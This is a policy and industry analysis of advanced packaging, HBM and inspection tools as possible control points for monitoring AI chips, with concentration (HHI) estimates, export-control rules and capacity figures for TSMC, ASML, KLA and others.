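# Advanced packaging and metrology as chokepoints for monitoring AI hardware

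## How AI chips are packaged and inspected, and what makes a stage a chokepoint

An AI accelerator is a processor for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Most accelerators today have one or more processor dies (single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) next to stacks of memory in a shared package. The industry calls the stage where these parts are assembled advanced packaging. Manufacturers check the parts with inspection tools, measuring tools and electrical testers before, during and after this stage.

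A government that wants to limit who obtains AI hardware, or to know how much of it exists and where, has to choose a stage of production at which to act. Lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light, has drawn most of the attention because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips. Packaging and measurement are less familiar options, and how well they would work as chokepoints depends a good deal on what physically happens at those stages.

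### From wafer to finished package

Nvidia says its Rubin GPU has two compute dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and up to 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of memory chips stacked vertically, in this case twelve high. Rubin has eight of these stacks, so the packager has to join ten separately made components.

The compute dies begin on a wafer at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs. Once TSMC has patterned the wafer, a machine called a prober presses fine contacts onto each die while a tester sends signals through it. This step, called wafer test, is done early to save money, because one bad die in a package ruins the good ones around it. Synopsys, a chip-design software company, calculates that if four dies each have a 90% chance of working, only about 65% of packages will work (0.9⁴), even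 with flawless assembly. At 80% per die, the figure falls to 41%. With ten components, as in Rubin, even 99% apiece leaves roughly one package in ten defective.

A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, a step called dicing. Sawing can damage their edges, and chipmakers are adding another test after it.

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron build the HBM stacks, test them and ship them as known-good parts. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerators Usher In New Era For IC Test*, a base die at the bottom of each stack checks the memory above it, and HBM can account for more than half the cost of the package.

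In TSMC's CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) process, a thin wiring layer called the interposer sits beneath the dies and the stacks and connects them. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes how the original silicon version is made. The foundry etches deep holes into a blank wafer, lines them and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias, which carry power and signals vertically. It then adds several layers of copper wiring on top, followed by rows of tiny solder-capped pillars called microbumps. The interposer has no transistors, so making it does not require the most advanced lithography, but it does require foundry equipment. Patel and colleagues noted that ASE and Amkor, two large outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), had to buy their interposers or bridges from a foundry such as UMC.

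The next step is called "chip on wafer." A bonding machine sets the compute dies and HBM stacks face down on the interposer wafer, and an oven melts the solder. Resin fills the gaps and encases the dies. The packager then flips the wafer and grinds the back of the interposer until it is about 0.1 mm thick, which exposes the copper vias.

The packager adds larger solder bumps, known as C4 bumps, to that exposed side. It then dices the wafer again, this time into complete modules, and solders each module to a substrate, a laminate that spreads the connections out to the scale of a circuit board. Teradyne, which sells test equipment, argues that manufacturers now need to probe modules before attaching them to substrates, so that a bad module doesn't waste a substrate. Teradyne stands to gain from more testing, but the yield arithmetic also supports its argument.

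The remaining steps are similar to those for any processor. Intel's *How Silicon Die Become Chip Packages* lists attaching a metal lid to spread heat, burn-in at high voltage and temperature to weed out weak parts, an electrical test, and a run under simulated customer conditions.

### Why ordinary packaging cannot supply the wiring

In an ordinary package, widely spaced bumps connect the dies directly to the organic substrate. *PlaceIT* (Iff, Bruggmann et al., 2025) gives a spacing of 150–200 micrometres for these bumps and 30–60 for microbumps on silicon, and reports that the microbumps allow about ten times as many wires. The gain is this large because the number of bumps in a given area is inversely proportional to the square of their spacing. A square millimetre holds about 44 bumps at a spacing of 150 micrometres and nearly 500 at 45.

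This matters because of HBM. The current standard, HBM4, specifies a 2,048-bit interface for each stack, according to the release on Business Wire, so eight stacks need 16,384 data lines, before counting power, ground or control signals. The bumps for the data lines alone would take up about 370 square millimetres at a spacing of 150 micrometres, more than a fifth of the combined area of two full-size dies, compared with 33 square millimetres at 45 micrometres. A designer restricted to an ordinary substrate would have to send the data over far fewer wires, and the processor would spend much of its time waiting for memory.

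The memory also has to sit right beside the processor because, according to Iff and colleagues, links on a silicon bridge or a transistor-free interposer can be at most 2–4 mm long.

TSMC's *CoWoS* page describes the three versions of CoWoS that the company sells. CoWoS-S uses a single piece of silicon as the interposer, up to about 2,700 square millimetres, or 3.3 times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with copper wiring in polymer, which is coarser but flexible, and has been in volume production since 2023. CoWoS-L, in volume production since 2024, embeds small pieces of silicon in a moulded interposer, so the densest wiring runs only where dies need to exchange data. TSMC recommends CoWoS-L or CoWoS-R for interposers above the 3.3-times limit.

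Intel's alternative, the Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB), replaces the large interposer with a small piece of silicon that sits in a cavity in the substrate, under the edges of two neighbouring dies. Only the bumps above the bridge need fine spacing. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical vias through the bridge to bring power to HBM. Intel's *Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) revolutionizes chip packaging interconnect technology* (2025) also promotes EMIB-T as a way to convert designs from other packaging technologies. A rule aimed narrowly at large silicon interposers would miss EMIB, and a customer that TSMC turned away might be able to use Intel instead.

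### Inspection, metrology and electrical test

This process involves three kinds of checking that people outside the industry often confuse. Inspection looks for defects, such as a stray particle or a void in a solder bump. Metrology measures whether a feature has the intended size, thickness or position. The industry groups inspection and metrology under the name "process control." Electrical testing checks whether the finished circuit works by passing current through it.

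| | Example tool | On the wafer | On the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Optical inspection system | Finds particles and pattern flaws between process steps | Finds faulty bumps; X-ray versions examine bumps hidden under a die |
| Metrology | CD-SEM, an electron microscope that measures widths | Measures line widths and hole diameters | Measures vias, wiring and microbump profiles |
| Electrical test | Automated test equipment | Tests each die through a prober | Tests the module, then the finished package |

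Hitachi High-Tech's *Metrology and Inspection* uses wafer measurements as its examples, with lines as narrow as 28 nanometres. Package dimensions are usually measured in micrometres, but much of the structure is hidden. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Leads The Way To Defect-Free Bumps* describes X-ray tools for hidden bumps and laser methods that measure the height of exposed ones.

The terms are looser in practice than in the table. Teradyne counts X-ray and optical inspection as metrology, and many optical systems both find flaws and measure heights. Market shares for "metrology" are therefore comparable only if they cover the same tools.

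Electrical test is easier to distinguish from inspection and metrology. A bump can look perfect and still fail to conduct, so the links between processor and memory can be properly tested only after assembly. Factories often inspect or measure only a sample of wafers, but they test every die and package they intend to sell. Testing therefore leaves a record for each unit, which matters for monitoring. Factories use process control to find out why their output is poor, and without good tools for it they will struggle to improve their yield.

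### Five criteria for a control point

A chokepoint is a production stage that few suppliers control and that buyers cannot quickly replace. A government would want both properties, but three others determine whether it can use the stage to monitor AI hardware in particular.

Concentration is the easiest to put a number on. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

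$$\text{HHI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of firm $i$ in percent and $n$ is the number of firms. If three firms hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If they hold 80%, 10% and 10%, it is 6,600. A single supplier scores 10,000. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated. The score depends on how the market is defined, so ASML scores 10,000 in EUV machines and less in lithography as a whole. The index also doesn't show where the firms are or how fast another could enter.

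AI-specificity is the share of a stage's output that goes into AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading US designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, while advanced packaging and HBM went almost entirely to AI. A restriction on leading-edge logic would therefore mostly affect phones, PCs and networking equipment. Epoch AI expects AI's share of advanced wafers to grow as designs such as Rubin move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

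Traceability is how far an outsider can establish where an item was made, who holds it and where it is now. A lithography machine is easy to keep track of because it fills a room and depends on its maker for service. A packaged accelerator is harder to trace because it is small, valuable and easy to resell. A stage can also be traceable in a weaker sense if the firms that run it keep records that an auditor could cross-check.

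Time to replace is how long a buyer who has lost access takes to find or build a substitute. It is the hardest of the five to estimate, partly because the control itself affects how long replacement takes. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch distinguish two responses by Chinese firms: "design out", switching to non-US suppliers of the same thing, and "design around", developing a technology that avoids the restricted one. They treat advanced packaging as a leading case of designing around, since joining several older dies can partly substitute for a single newer one. The work was funded by Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, which sell equipment to chipmakers and lose sales under such controls. The mechanism is plausible regardless of the funding, but its speed is uncertain.

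The last criterion is legal reach, or whether a government has authority over the firms that run the stage. The United States has such authority well beyond its borders.

### How US export controls apply to foreign-made goods

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, sort sensitive goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Code 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and, since December 2024, HBM. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Codes that begin with 3B cover production, inspection and test equipment. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the ECCN, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Controls can apply to a whole country or only to named companies or particular activities, such as making advanced chips. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s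 Updated Export Controls* describes both types in the December 2024 rules, which also added controls on equipment for advanced packaging.

Most accelerators are made in Taiwan, but the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can still apply to them. The EAR cover foreign-made goods in two main ways. One is the *de minimis* rule, which applies when controlled US content exceeds a set share of a product's value. The threshold is 25% for most destinations and lower in some cases.

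The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can apply to a product with no American parts. For the rule to apply, the product must be the direct result of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant whose major equipment is a result of such technology. The product, together with its destination or buyer, must also fall within the categories BIS has written into the rule. TSMC's factories use American deposition, etching and inspection tools, so an AI chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds and is bound for China needs a US licence even if it ships directly from Taiwan.

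This authority weakens as American technology drops out of the production line, which gives Chinese chipmakers another reason to buy domestic tools. It also does little to control knowledge that has already been transferred. Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* describes a packaging licence that the American chip designer AMD granted in 2016 in a deal backed by the Chinese state. The licence covers plants in China and Malaysia, allows work for any customer and has no expiry date. The US packaging controls of 2025 came too late to undo it.

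### Denying goods and observing them

Governments can use a control point to deny others a product, tool or service, or to observe how many chips exist, who bought them and where they went. How much each of the five criteria matters depends on the goal.

Denial depends on concentration, legal reach and a long replacement time. It can work without AI-specificity, but it then harms other industries more. Observation depends on traceability, AI-specificity, and firms that keep honest records and will share them. It can work even where substitutes exist, if customers have no strong reason to switch.

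EUV lithography is a good stage at which to deny access, because it has only one supplier and nobody has replaced it quickly. But a government that knew the location of every EUV machine would still know little about AI chip output, because the same machines print phone processors. Final test is more useful for counting chips, since every accelerator passes through it and gets an individual result. Refusing to test one customer's chips would achieve much less than denying it EUV, because many companies can test a finished package.

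Using one stage both to cut off customers and to monitor them creates a conflict. A customer who expects to be cut off will stockpile, then look for a supplier outside the system, whose records inspectors will not see. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, the month BIS announced its HBM restrictions. Samsung could at least see those sales, but neither Samsung nor TSMC would have records of memory that a Chinese company makes and packages in China.

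## Measuring how concentrated advanced packaging is, compared with lithography

The benchmark is EUV lithography, which has a single supplier and therefore a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of 10,000. The HHI for advanced packaging is less certain, because an analyst has to decide which kinds of packaging belong in the market and guess TSMC's capacity, which the company doesn't publish.

### EUV machines and who buys them

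ASML sold only 48 EUV lithography machines in 2025, up from 44 in 2024, according to its *Financial performance*. Four were high-NA machines, a newer type whose wider optics print finer features. A high-NA machine costs around $400 million, roughly twice as much as a standard low-NA machine, according to TrendForce's *Behind TSMC’s High-NA EUV Deferral* (2026).

In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its low-NA capacity at about 65 systems for the year. It planned to increase this by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and was looking into a further 30% increase in 2028, to about 110. Three months later, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that even this expansion would not meet demand. He says in the *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and occasionally 2030.

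Only about half a dozen companies buy EUV machines: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK hynix, Micron and the Japanese start-up Rapidus. TSMC had 56% of the installed machines in 2023, up from 50% in 2020, according to press figures quoted by TrendForce. Its lead may be shrinking as memory makers buy more. South Korea, home of Samsung and SK hynix, accounted for 45% of ASML's sales in the first quarter of 2026, up from 22% the quarter before. However, a few deliveries can greatly change a country's share in a single quarter, and ASML also sells older types of machine in South Korea.

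ASML's yearly counts of EUV systems add up to roughly 300 from 2018, when it shipped the first one for volume production, through 2025. Nearly all of them are probably still running, since about 95% of the lithography systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years remain in use, according to its *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025. Capacity has grown faster than the number of machines, because the current low-NA model exposes 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than the one before it, and ASML also upgrades machines customers already own.

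### CoWoS capacity

The usual measure of packaging capacity is the number of 300 mm wafers that TSMC's CoWoS lines can process in a month. Epoch AI takes year-end benchmarks from the trade press and market analysts, mainly SemiWiki, TrendForce and DigiTimes.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Midpoint | Growth of midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 14,500 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 37,500 | 159% |
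| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 | 87% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 | 100,000 | 43% |

Measured at the midpoints of the estimated ranges, packaging capacity grew almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The number of EUV machines worldwide grew by less than 50% over the same period.

The forecasts for the end of 2026 differ by 20,000 wafers a month, which is more than TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity three years earlier. Forecasts beyond that date are more speculative. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk that TSMC will reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, doubling the 2026 midpoint within a year. In July, equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide up the orders, and their lead times were at least seven to nine months. Tools ordered in August 2026 would therefore arrive between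 March and May 2027 at the earliest, and TSMC would then have to install and qualify them. If the 200,000 figure is right, it is more likely a level for late 2027 than an average for the year. TSMC has not published a 2028 target to compare with ASML's.

Epoch AI draws a straight line between these year-end figures, which gives an average of about 54,000 wafers a month for 2025, or some 645,000 for the year. Multiplying the 2025 year-end midpoint by twelve gives 840,000, which is too high because TSMC began the year with little more than half the capacity it ended with. Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia, 377,000 wafers, is 58% of the 645,000 total.

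### Market shares and the HHI

It is more useful to measure concentration across all packaging that joins AI processors to HBM than across CoWoS alone. CoWoS is TSMC's own process, so TSMC has close to 100% of a market defined that way and the HHI is near 10,000, just as Intel has a monopoly in EMIB. In the broader market, TSMC competes with ASE (including its subsidiary SPIL), Amkor, Intel and Samsung.

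TSMC plausibly holds 70–90% of that market. The upper end fits Epoch AI's description of CoWoS as the technology in virtually all high-end accelerators. The lower end allows for packaging done by OSATs and on Intel's and Samsung's own lines. The splits below are working assumptions, because these companies do not report AI packaging separately.

| TSMC | ASE/SPIL | Amkor | Intel | Samsung | HHI |
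|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 8,134 |
| 80% | 10% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 6,536 |
| 70% | 15% | 5% | 6% | 4% | 5,202 |

Errors in the smaller shares hardly affect the result. If TSMC has a share of $s$ percent and four rivals divide the rest, the index must lie within these limits:

$$s^2 + \frac{(100-s)^2}{4} \;\le\; \text{HHI} \;\le\; s^2 + (100-s)^2$$

With TSMC at 80% of the market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is between 6,500 and 6,800, however the other four firms divide the rest. An analyst with limited time should therefore focus on estimating TSMC's share. The US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market isn't useful here, because even five firms with equal shares would score 2,000.

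TSMC's share also depends on which step is counted. In CoWoS, placing the dies on the interposer and attaching the finished module to its substrate are separate steps. TSMC outsources some of the second step to SPIL and other OSATs, so two companies handle some accelerators. TSMC's share of the first step is probably close to the top of the range, and its share of the second is lower.

A broader definition of advanced packaging would give a much lower concentration index. TSMC packages iPhone processors with a different advanced process, and ASE and Amkor do large volumes of dense packaging for phones and networking equipment. A rule that referred to "advanced packaging" without mentioning HBM or interposers would cover that broader market.

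### Plants and the tools inside them

TSMC's packaging lines are better compared with leading-edge logic manufacturing than with ASML, because TSMC runs plants while ASML sells tools. Epoch AI models TSMC's share of world capacity at 5 nanometres and below as 85–95%, with 90% as the central case.

| | Leading-edge logic | Packaging for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tool suppliers | EUV: one firm, HHI 10,000 | Several firms, varying by step |
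| Plants | TSMC 85–95%, HHI about 7,300–9,050 | TSMC 70–90% (assumed), HHI about 5,200–8,100 |

By this measure, packaging plants are, if anything, slightly less concentrated than the fabs that supply them, and TSMC dominates both. Nearly every processor die that reaches a CoWoS line came out of a TSMC fab a few weeks earlier. A government that can get TSMC to stop making wafers for a customer therefore gains little by also having it refuse to package them. Control over packaging is useful mainly when the dies come from another foundry.

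TSMC's dominance in logic may also weaken. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was expected in the third. Both companies also have their own packaging lines, so a chip designer that switched to either could stop using TSMC for both fabrication and packaging.

No single company dominates packaging tools the way ASML dominates lithography. Disco, a Japanese company, dominates the market for the saws and grinders that cut and thin wafers. Besi of the Netherlands, ASMPT of Singapore and Hanmi of South Korea all sell bonding machines, and the American firm KLA leads in process control. A packaging line needs all of these steps, so how strong a control could be depends on the tool that is hardest to replace, which an average across all packaging tools would hide.

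New suppliers can also enter this market, whereas none has managed to enter EUV. ASML itself entered in 2025, when it shipped its first product for advanced packaging, the XT:260, a scanner that uses an older and much longer wavelength of light than EUV. ASML says it is up to four times as productive as existing machines. TrendForce relays a Korean press report, based on patents, that ASML is also working on a hybrid bonder, a machine that joins copper pads directly, without solder. Samsung and SK hynix may need such machines for future HBM. ASML's entry makes packaging lithography less concentrated for now, but a fourfold gain in productivity could eventually push the older suppliers out.

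### Where the plants are

The main sites are in very few countries.

| Company | Main existing sites for this work | Major additions |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan: Longtan, Zhunan, Taichung, Tainan, Chiayi | Taiwan; Arizona |
| ASE/SPIL | Taiwan: Kaohsiung and the Taichung area | Taiwan; Malaysia |
| Amkor | South Korea: Incheon | Arizona |
| Intel | United States: New Mexico | Malaysia: Penang |
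| Samsung | South Korea: Cheonan | South Korea |

If all of ASE's share is assigned to Taiwan, Taiwan has 85–95% of the world's AI packaging under the three splits above. The HHI by country rather than by company is then about 7,300–9,000. The company index counts ASE as a rival to TSMC, but ASE doesn't give buyers a supplier outside Taiwan.

This geography helps a government that wants to observe production. Most of the world's AI accelerators pass through TSMC packaging lines in five places in Taiwan, whereas an inspector following EUV machines would have to visit roughly 300 of them across Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan and Ireland. But monitoring through packaging depends on the consent of both Taiwan and TSMC.

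American fabs have not yet reduced the concentration of advanced packaging in Taiwan. TSMC makes accelerator dies in Phoenix, where it and Nvidia presented the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell processors in October 2025. Amkor broke ground the same month on a packaging campus in nearby Peoria and expects to start production there in early 2028. Until Amkor or TSMC opens a packaging line in Arizona, essentially all the Phoenix output that needs CoWoS has to go to Taiwan. Intel's plant in New Mexico could package some of these chips with EMIB instead, if the designer has adapted them.

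### How much of the capacity goes into AI

Advanced packaging is far more specific to AI than lithography is. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025 and about 90% of the world's HBM by value, but only about 10% of leading-edge logic. Nvidia alone used 58.5% of the CoWoS, 69% of the HBM and 7% of the logic. Apple probably used more wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre family than all four AI designers combined.

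Epoch AI's method estimates both demand and supply. For demand, it infers how many chips each designer sold each quarter, largely from company revenue. It then shifts those sales back by about ten weeks for logic wafers and eight weeks for packaging and memory, because manufacturers use these inputs before the chips are sold. It adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold, including those they could not sell because of export controls. Finally, it uses die sizes, package sizes and yields to convert the chip counts into numbers of wafers and the dollar value of the HBM.

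Epoch AI estimates the supply of each component differently. For wafers, it divides TSMC's reported revenue from each process generation by an estimated price per wafer ($17,500 at 5 nanometres, $20,000 at 3), then scales the result up to include other foundries. For CoWoS it uses the year-end benchmarks, and for HBM it uses the memory makers' revenue and market shares. It then divides each designer's demand by supply to get that designer's share. Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and reports the median.

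Epoch AI has published other figures, which are easier to reconcile than they look. In a separate analysis, it puts the four designers' share at over 90% of CoWoS and about 12% of leading-edge logic. In the announcement of its components explorer, it gives 80–85% and 11%.

The 80–85% range applies to the period after TSMC expanded. Epoch AI's estimates for the last three quarters of 2025 are 83%, 86% and 84%. Its first-quarter estimate is 99%, which raises the average for the year to 87%.

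The figure of over 90% covers a different twelve months from the 87% figure. Epoch AI moved its supply window back eight weeks to match when TSMC was packaging the chips sold in 2025. The window therefore includes the end of 2024, when CoWoS was scarcest, and excludes the end of 2025, when there was more of it. Applying the quarterly shares to a window two months earlier raises 87% to about 89%. The rest of the gap is probably because the two calculations handle unsold inventory differently.

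Logic follows the same pattern. Twelve percent of the 3.2–3.5 million wafers in the earlier window is about 400,000, and ten percent of the roughly 3.8 million wafers that Epoch AI estimates for calendar 2025 is about 380,000. The number of AI wafers is nearly the same in both calculations, but the totals differ.

The 87% probably understates how specific CoWoS is to AI, because the remaining 13% includes unused capacity and accelerators from designers Epoch AI does not track, as well as products unrelated to AI. The figure covers only TSMC's CoWoS, not Amkor's or ASE's lines, which may serve a different mix of customers.

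Epoch AI compares its results with outside estimates, and most are close. It estimates AMD's 2025 use at 55,000 CoWoS wafers, against JP Morgan's 52,000. The gap is wider for Google, at 81,000 against JP Morgan's 96,000, perhaps because JP Morgan counts everything made through Google's partner Broadcom. Some of the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because SemiWiki supplies many of the capacity benchmarks and also some of the market shares used as a check. An error in SemiWiki's view of TSMC could affect both.

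Still, Chinese stockpiling has already shown up in the unexplained remainder. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the four designers accounted for only 64% of HBM sales, leaving $2.65 billion with other buyers. Stockpiling explains much of that, since Epoch AI estimates that Samsung's December shipments alone were worth $1.3–1.7 billion. The remainder fell to about $940 million in the next quarter. Purchases as large as the stockpiling are therefore visible even in estimates made from public documents, but a small diversion would be lost in the error.

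### Whether the bottleneck has moved to memory

Epoch AI argues that packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and that HBM then became the main limit. This fits the change in the four designers' share of each. Their share of CoWoS fell from 99% to the mid-80s during 2025, while their share of HBM rose to 97% in the last quarter. Their spending on HBM rose from $12.1 billion in 2024 to $31.5 billion in 2025, while their spending on CoWoS roughly doubled to $8.3 billion.

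The two percentages are not quite comparable, though. Epoch AI measures HBM supply by what the memory makers sold, so the total excludes idle capacity. It measures CoWoS supply by what TSMC's lines could have processed, so a CoWoS share of 84% could mean either that the remaining 16% of capacity was idle or that other customers used it. Export controls also raised the designers' share of HBM by removing Chinese buyers, and would have raised it even without a shortage.

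Buyers' behavior is better evidence of the HBM shortage. All three memory makers had effectively sold out, and according to Epoch AI, large customers reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. It also found that the slack in packaging was uneven, with inventories building up in CoWoS-S, the version with a single silicon interposer, while CoWoS-L, which Nvidia's Blackwell uses, stayed tight.

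Packaging was in short supply again by 2026, if the earlier shortage had ever ended. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Wei was answering a question about a competitor and had an incentive to stress demand, but in September *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) also described shortages in packaging and in TSMC's two most advanced logic processes. TechInsights had reported a shortage of leading-edge foundry capacity in June.

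HBM became the tightest component in the second half of 2025 and may still be, but packaging has not become plentiful. The shortages are also linked. Memory makers need EUV machines to expand, and they compete with the foundries that make the processors to get them. More packaging capacity would not help a designer who can't get the memory to put in the package.

Concentration is a more durable basis for choosing a control point than scarcity. TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity during 2025, and the bottleneck moved within two quarters. A government that chose the scarcest input would have picked packaging in January 2025 and memory by December. HBM has three major suppliers, so its HHI is at least 3,333, but it could easily be less concentrated than packaging even while it is scarcer.

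### How long TSMC's lead could last

A shortage strengthens TSMC for a while, because every designer wants a place in its queue, but it also sends customers elsewhere. Wei took a question about Intel's EMIB in July, and Wang reports that TSMC's OSAT partners are expanding. An OSAT that takes overflow from TSMC works on TSMC's orders, so TSMC probably knows what passes through the OSAT's lines. If a designer moves to EMIB, TSMC no longer sees the packaging at all.

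Packaging capacity is quick to build by industry standards. Amkor plans to start production in Arizona a little over two years after breaking ground, and TSMC has expanded existing sites faster. ASML needed more than ten years to bring high-NA EUV machines close to volume production, according to Fouquet in the *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, even though it already had customers, suppliers and a working earlier generation of EUV machines.

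Yet TSMC is growing so fast that rivals would have to build a lot of capacity to reduce its share even slightly. If TSMC reaches 200,000 wafers a month, rivals would need the equivalent of 50,000, more than TSMC had at the end of 2024, to bring its share down to 80%, and 200,000 to bring it down to 50%. If TSMC stops at 110,000, they would need 27,500 and 110,000 respectively. In either case, the HHI will probably stay above 5,000 for the next two years unless Intel wins several of the largest designers as customers at once.

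Panel-level packaging could eventually change the market more. It replaces the round wafer with a large rectangular panel, which wastes less space at the edges. In straight rows, five 100 by 80 mm packages fit on a 300 mm wafer and nine fit on a 310 mm square panel, although the panel has only 36% more area. The advantage grows with package size, and AI packages keep getting bigger.

Samsung and ASE have experience with panels, as do companies outside the usual group, such as the display maker Innolux and the Taiwanese OSAT Powertech. TSMC is also developing a panel version of CoWoS. The switch to panels requires new equipment and processes from everyone, so rivals could catch up or TSMC could extend its lead. Most of the rivals are also in Taiwan, so their success would lower the company index more than the country index. In either case, wafers per month will stop being a usable measure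 of capacity once much of the output comes from panels of several sizes.

Even when packaging is highly concentrated, a single excluded customer may be able to find another supplier. Epoch AI estimates that AMD used about 55,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, or some 4,600 a month. That is under 5% of the capacity forecast for TSMC at the end of 2026. An alternative supplier with a twentieth of that capacity could therefore package as many chips as AMD had packaged in 2025, if it could get the dies and the memory, and its presence would barely change the HHI.

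## Measuring how concentrated and traceable inspection and metrology tools are

A new packaging line outside TSMC would still need tools to inspect and measure its work, and so would the fab that made its dies. KLA, a California company, sells more of these tools than all its competitors combined. Its lead is much bigger for some types of tool than for others, and a Japanese company has a monopoly on one type.

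### Suppliers by type of tool

Suppliers do not publish comparable market shares for each type of tool, so the last column of the table shows, as a reference point, what the HHI would be if the listed suppliers split the segment equally. The real HHI is higher where one supplier leads.

| Segment | Main suppliers | HHI at equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Optical wafer inspection | KLA; Applied Materials (US) and Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) far behind | 3,333 |
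| Electron-beam inspection and measurement | Hitachi High-Tech, Applied Materials, KLA, ASML | 2,500 |
| Overlay metrology | KLA, ASML | 5,000 |
| Film and structure metrology | KLA, Onto (US), Nova (Israel) | 3,333 |
| EUV mask inspection using EUV light | Lasertec (Japan) | 10,000 |
| Package inspection | KLA, Onto, Camtek (Israel) | 3,333 |

Optical systems scan a wafer with light, compare neighbouring dies and flag any spot where they differ. KLA plausibly has 80% or more of this segment, which would put the HHI above 6,400. Wafer inspection is also KLA's largest business, with revenue of $4.85 billion in the nine months to March 2026, according to KLA's *Form 10-Q* (2026), compared with $1.98 billion for "patterning", which covers mask inspection and metrology.

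Electron beams resolve smaller features than light but scan slowly, so factories mostly use them to re-examine spots that an optical tool has flagged and to measure line widths. Hitachi High-Tech leads in width measurement, plausibly with around 70% of that market, and Applied Materials is strong in defect review. ASML entered the electron-beam market in 2016 by buying Hermes Microvision, a Taiwanese company. Denying a chipmaker electron-beam tools would require the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to act together.

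Overlay metrology measures how well one layer of a chip lines up with the layer beneath it. ASML competes with KLA here because its lithography machines use the measurements to correct their alignment. Film and structure tools measure a layer's thickness and the shape of its features.

Lasertec has the only true monopoly in the table. A mask is the master pattern that a lithography machine projects onto the wafer, so a single flaw can recur on every die. Lasertec's machine illuminates the mask with the same 13.5-nanometre light that an EUV scanner uses, which reveals some defects that longer wavelengths miss. Chipmakers can instead use KLA's deep ultraviolet mask inspection systems, examine masks more slowly with electron-beam tools, or print a test wafer and inspect that. Losing access to Lasertec would therefore slow a chipmaker down and lower its yield, but might not stop it.

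Package inspection is the segment closest to AI accelerators, and the ranking of its suppliers has changed quickly. KLA's management says the company ranked first in 2025 in process control for advanced wafer-level packaging, the steps done before the wafer is cut, according to MarketBeat's *KLA Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). KLA's share in advanced packaging quadrupled over four years, according to Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026). Customers who moved to KLA that quickly could probably move to Onto or Camtek too, so its lead here is a weaker basis for control than its older lead in wafer inspection.

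### How the definition of the market changes the HHI

The market analyst Castellano, in *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs*, estimates that KLA had 73.8% of the inspection and metrology market in 2025, up from 72.6% in 2024. Applied Materials came second with 9.8%. The two companies alone give

$$73.8^2 + 9.8^2 \approx 5{,}542$$

The other suppliers share the remaining 16.4%. If none of them is larger than Applied Materials, they add at most about 140 to the HHI, which puts it between roughly 5,540 and 5,680. This is near the bottom of the range for AI packaging plants and far below the HHI for EUV machines.

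KLA reports a smaller share for itself, 58% in its April 2026 slides, according to AllMind's *KLA Q3 FY2026 slides*. At that share, and with no rival above 15%, the HHI would be about 3,400–4,000.

Most of the gap probably arises because KLA and Castellano define the market differently. KLA's tool sales were about 7.4% of the world's spending on wafer equipment in 2025, or roughly $8.9 billion of the $120 billion or so that KLA estimates. (Quartr labels the 7.4% as the share of all process control, but KLA's finance chief, Bren Higgins, described the same growth target in July as applying to KLA's own share.) If $8.9 billion is 58% of the market, the whole market is about $15.3 billion, compared with Castellano's $12.9 billion. KLA is probably counting about $2.4 billion of tools that Castellano leaves out, in areas where KLA's rivals are stronger.

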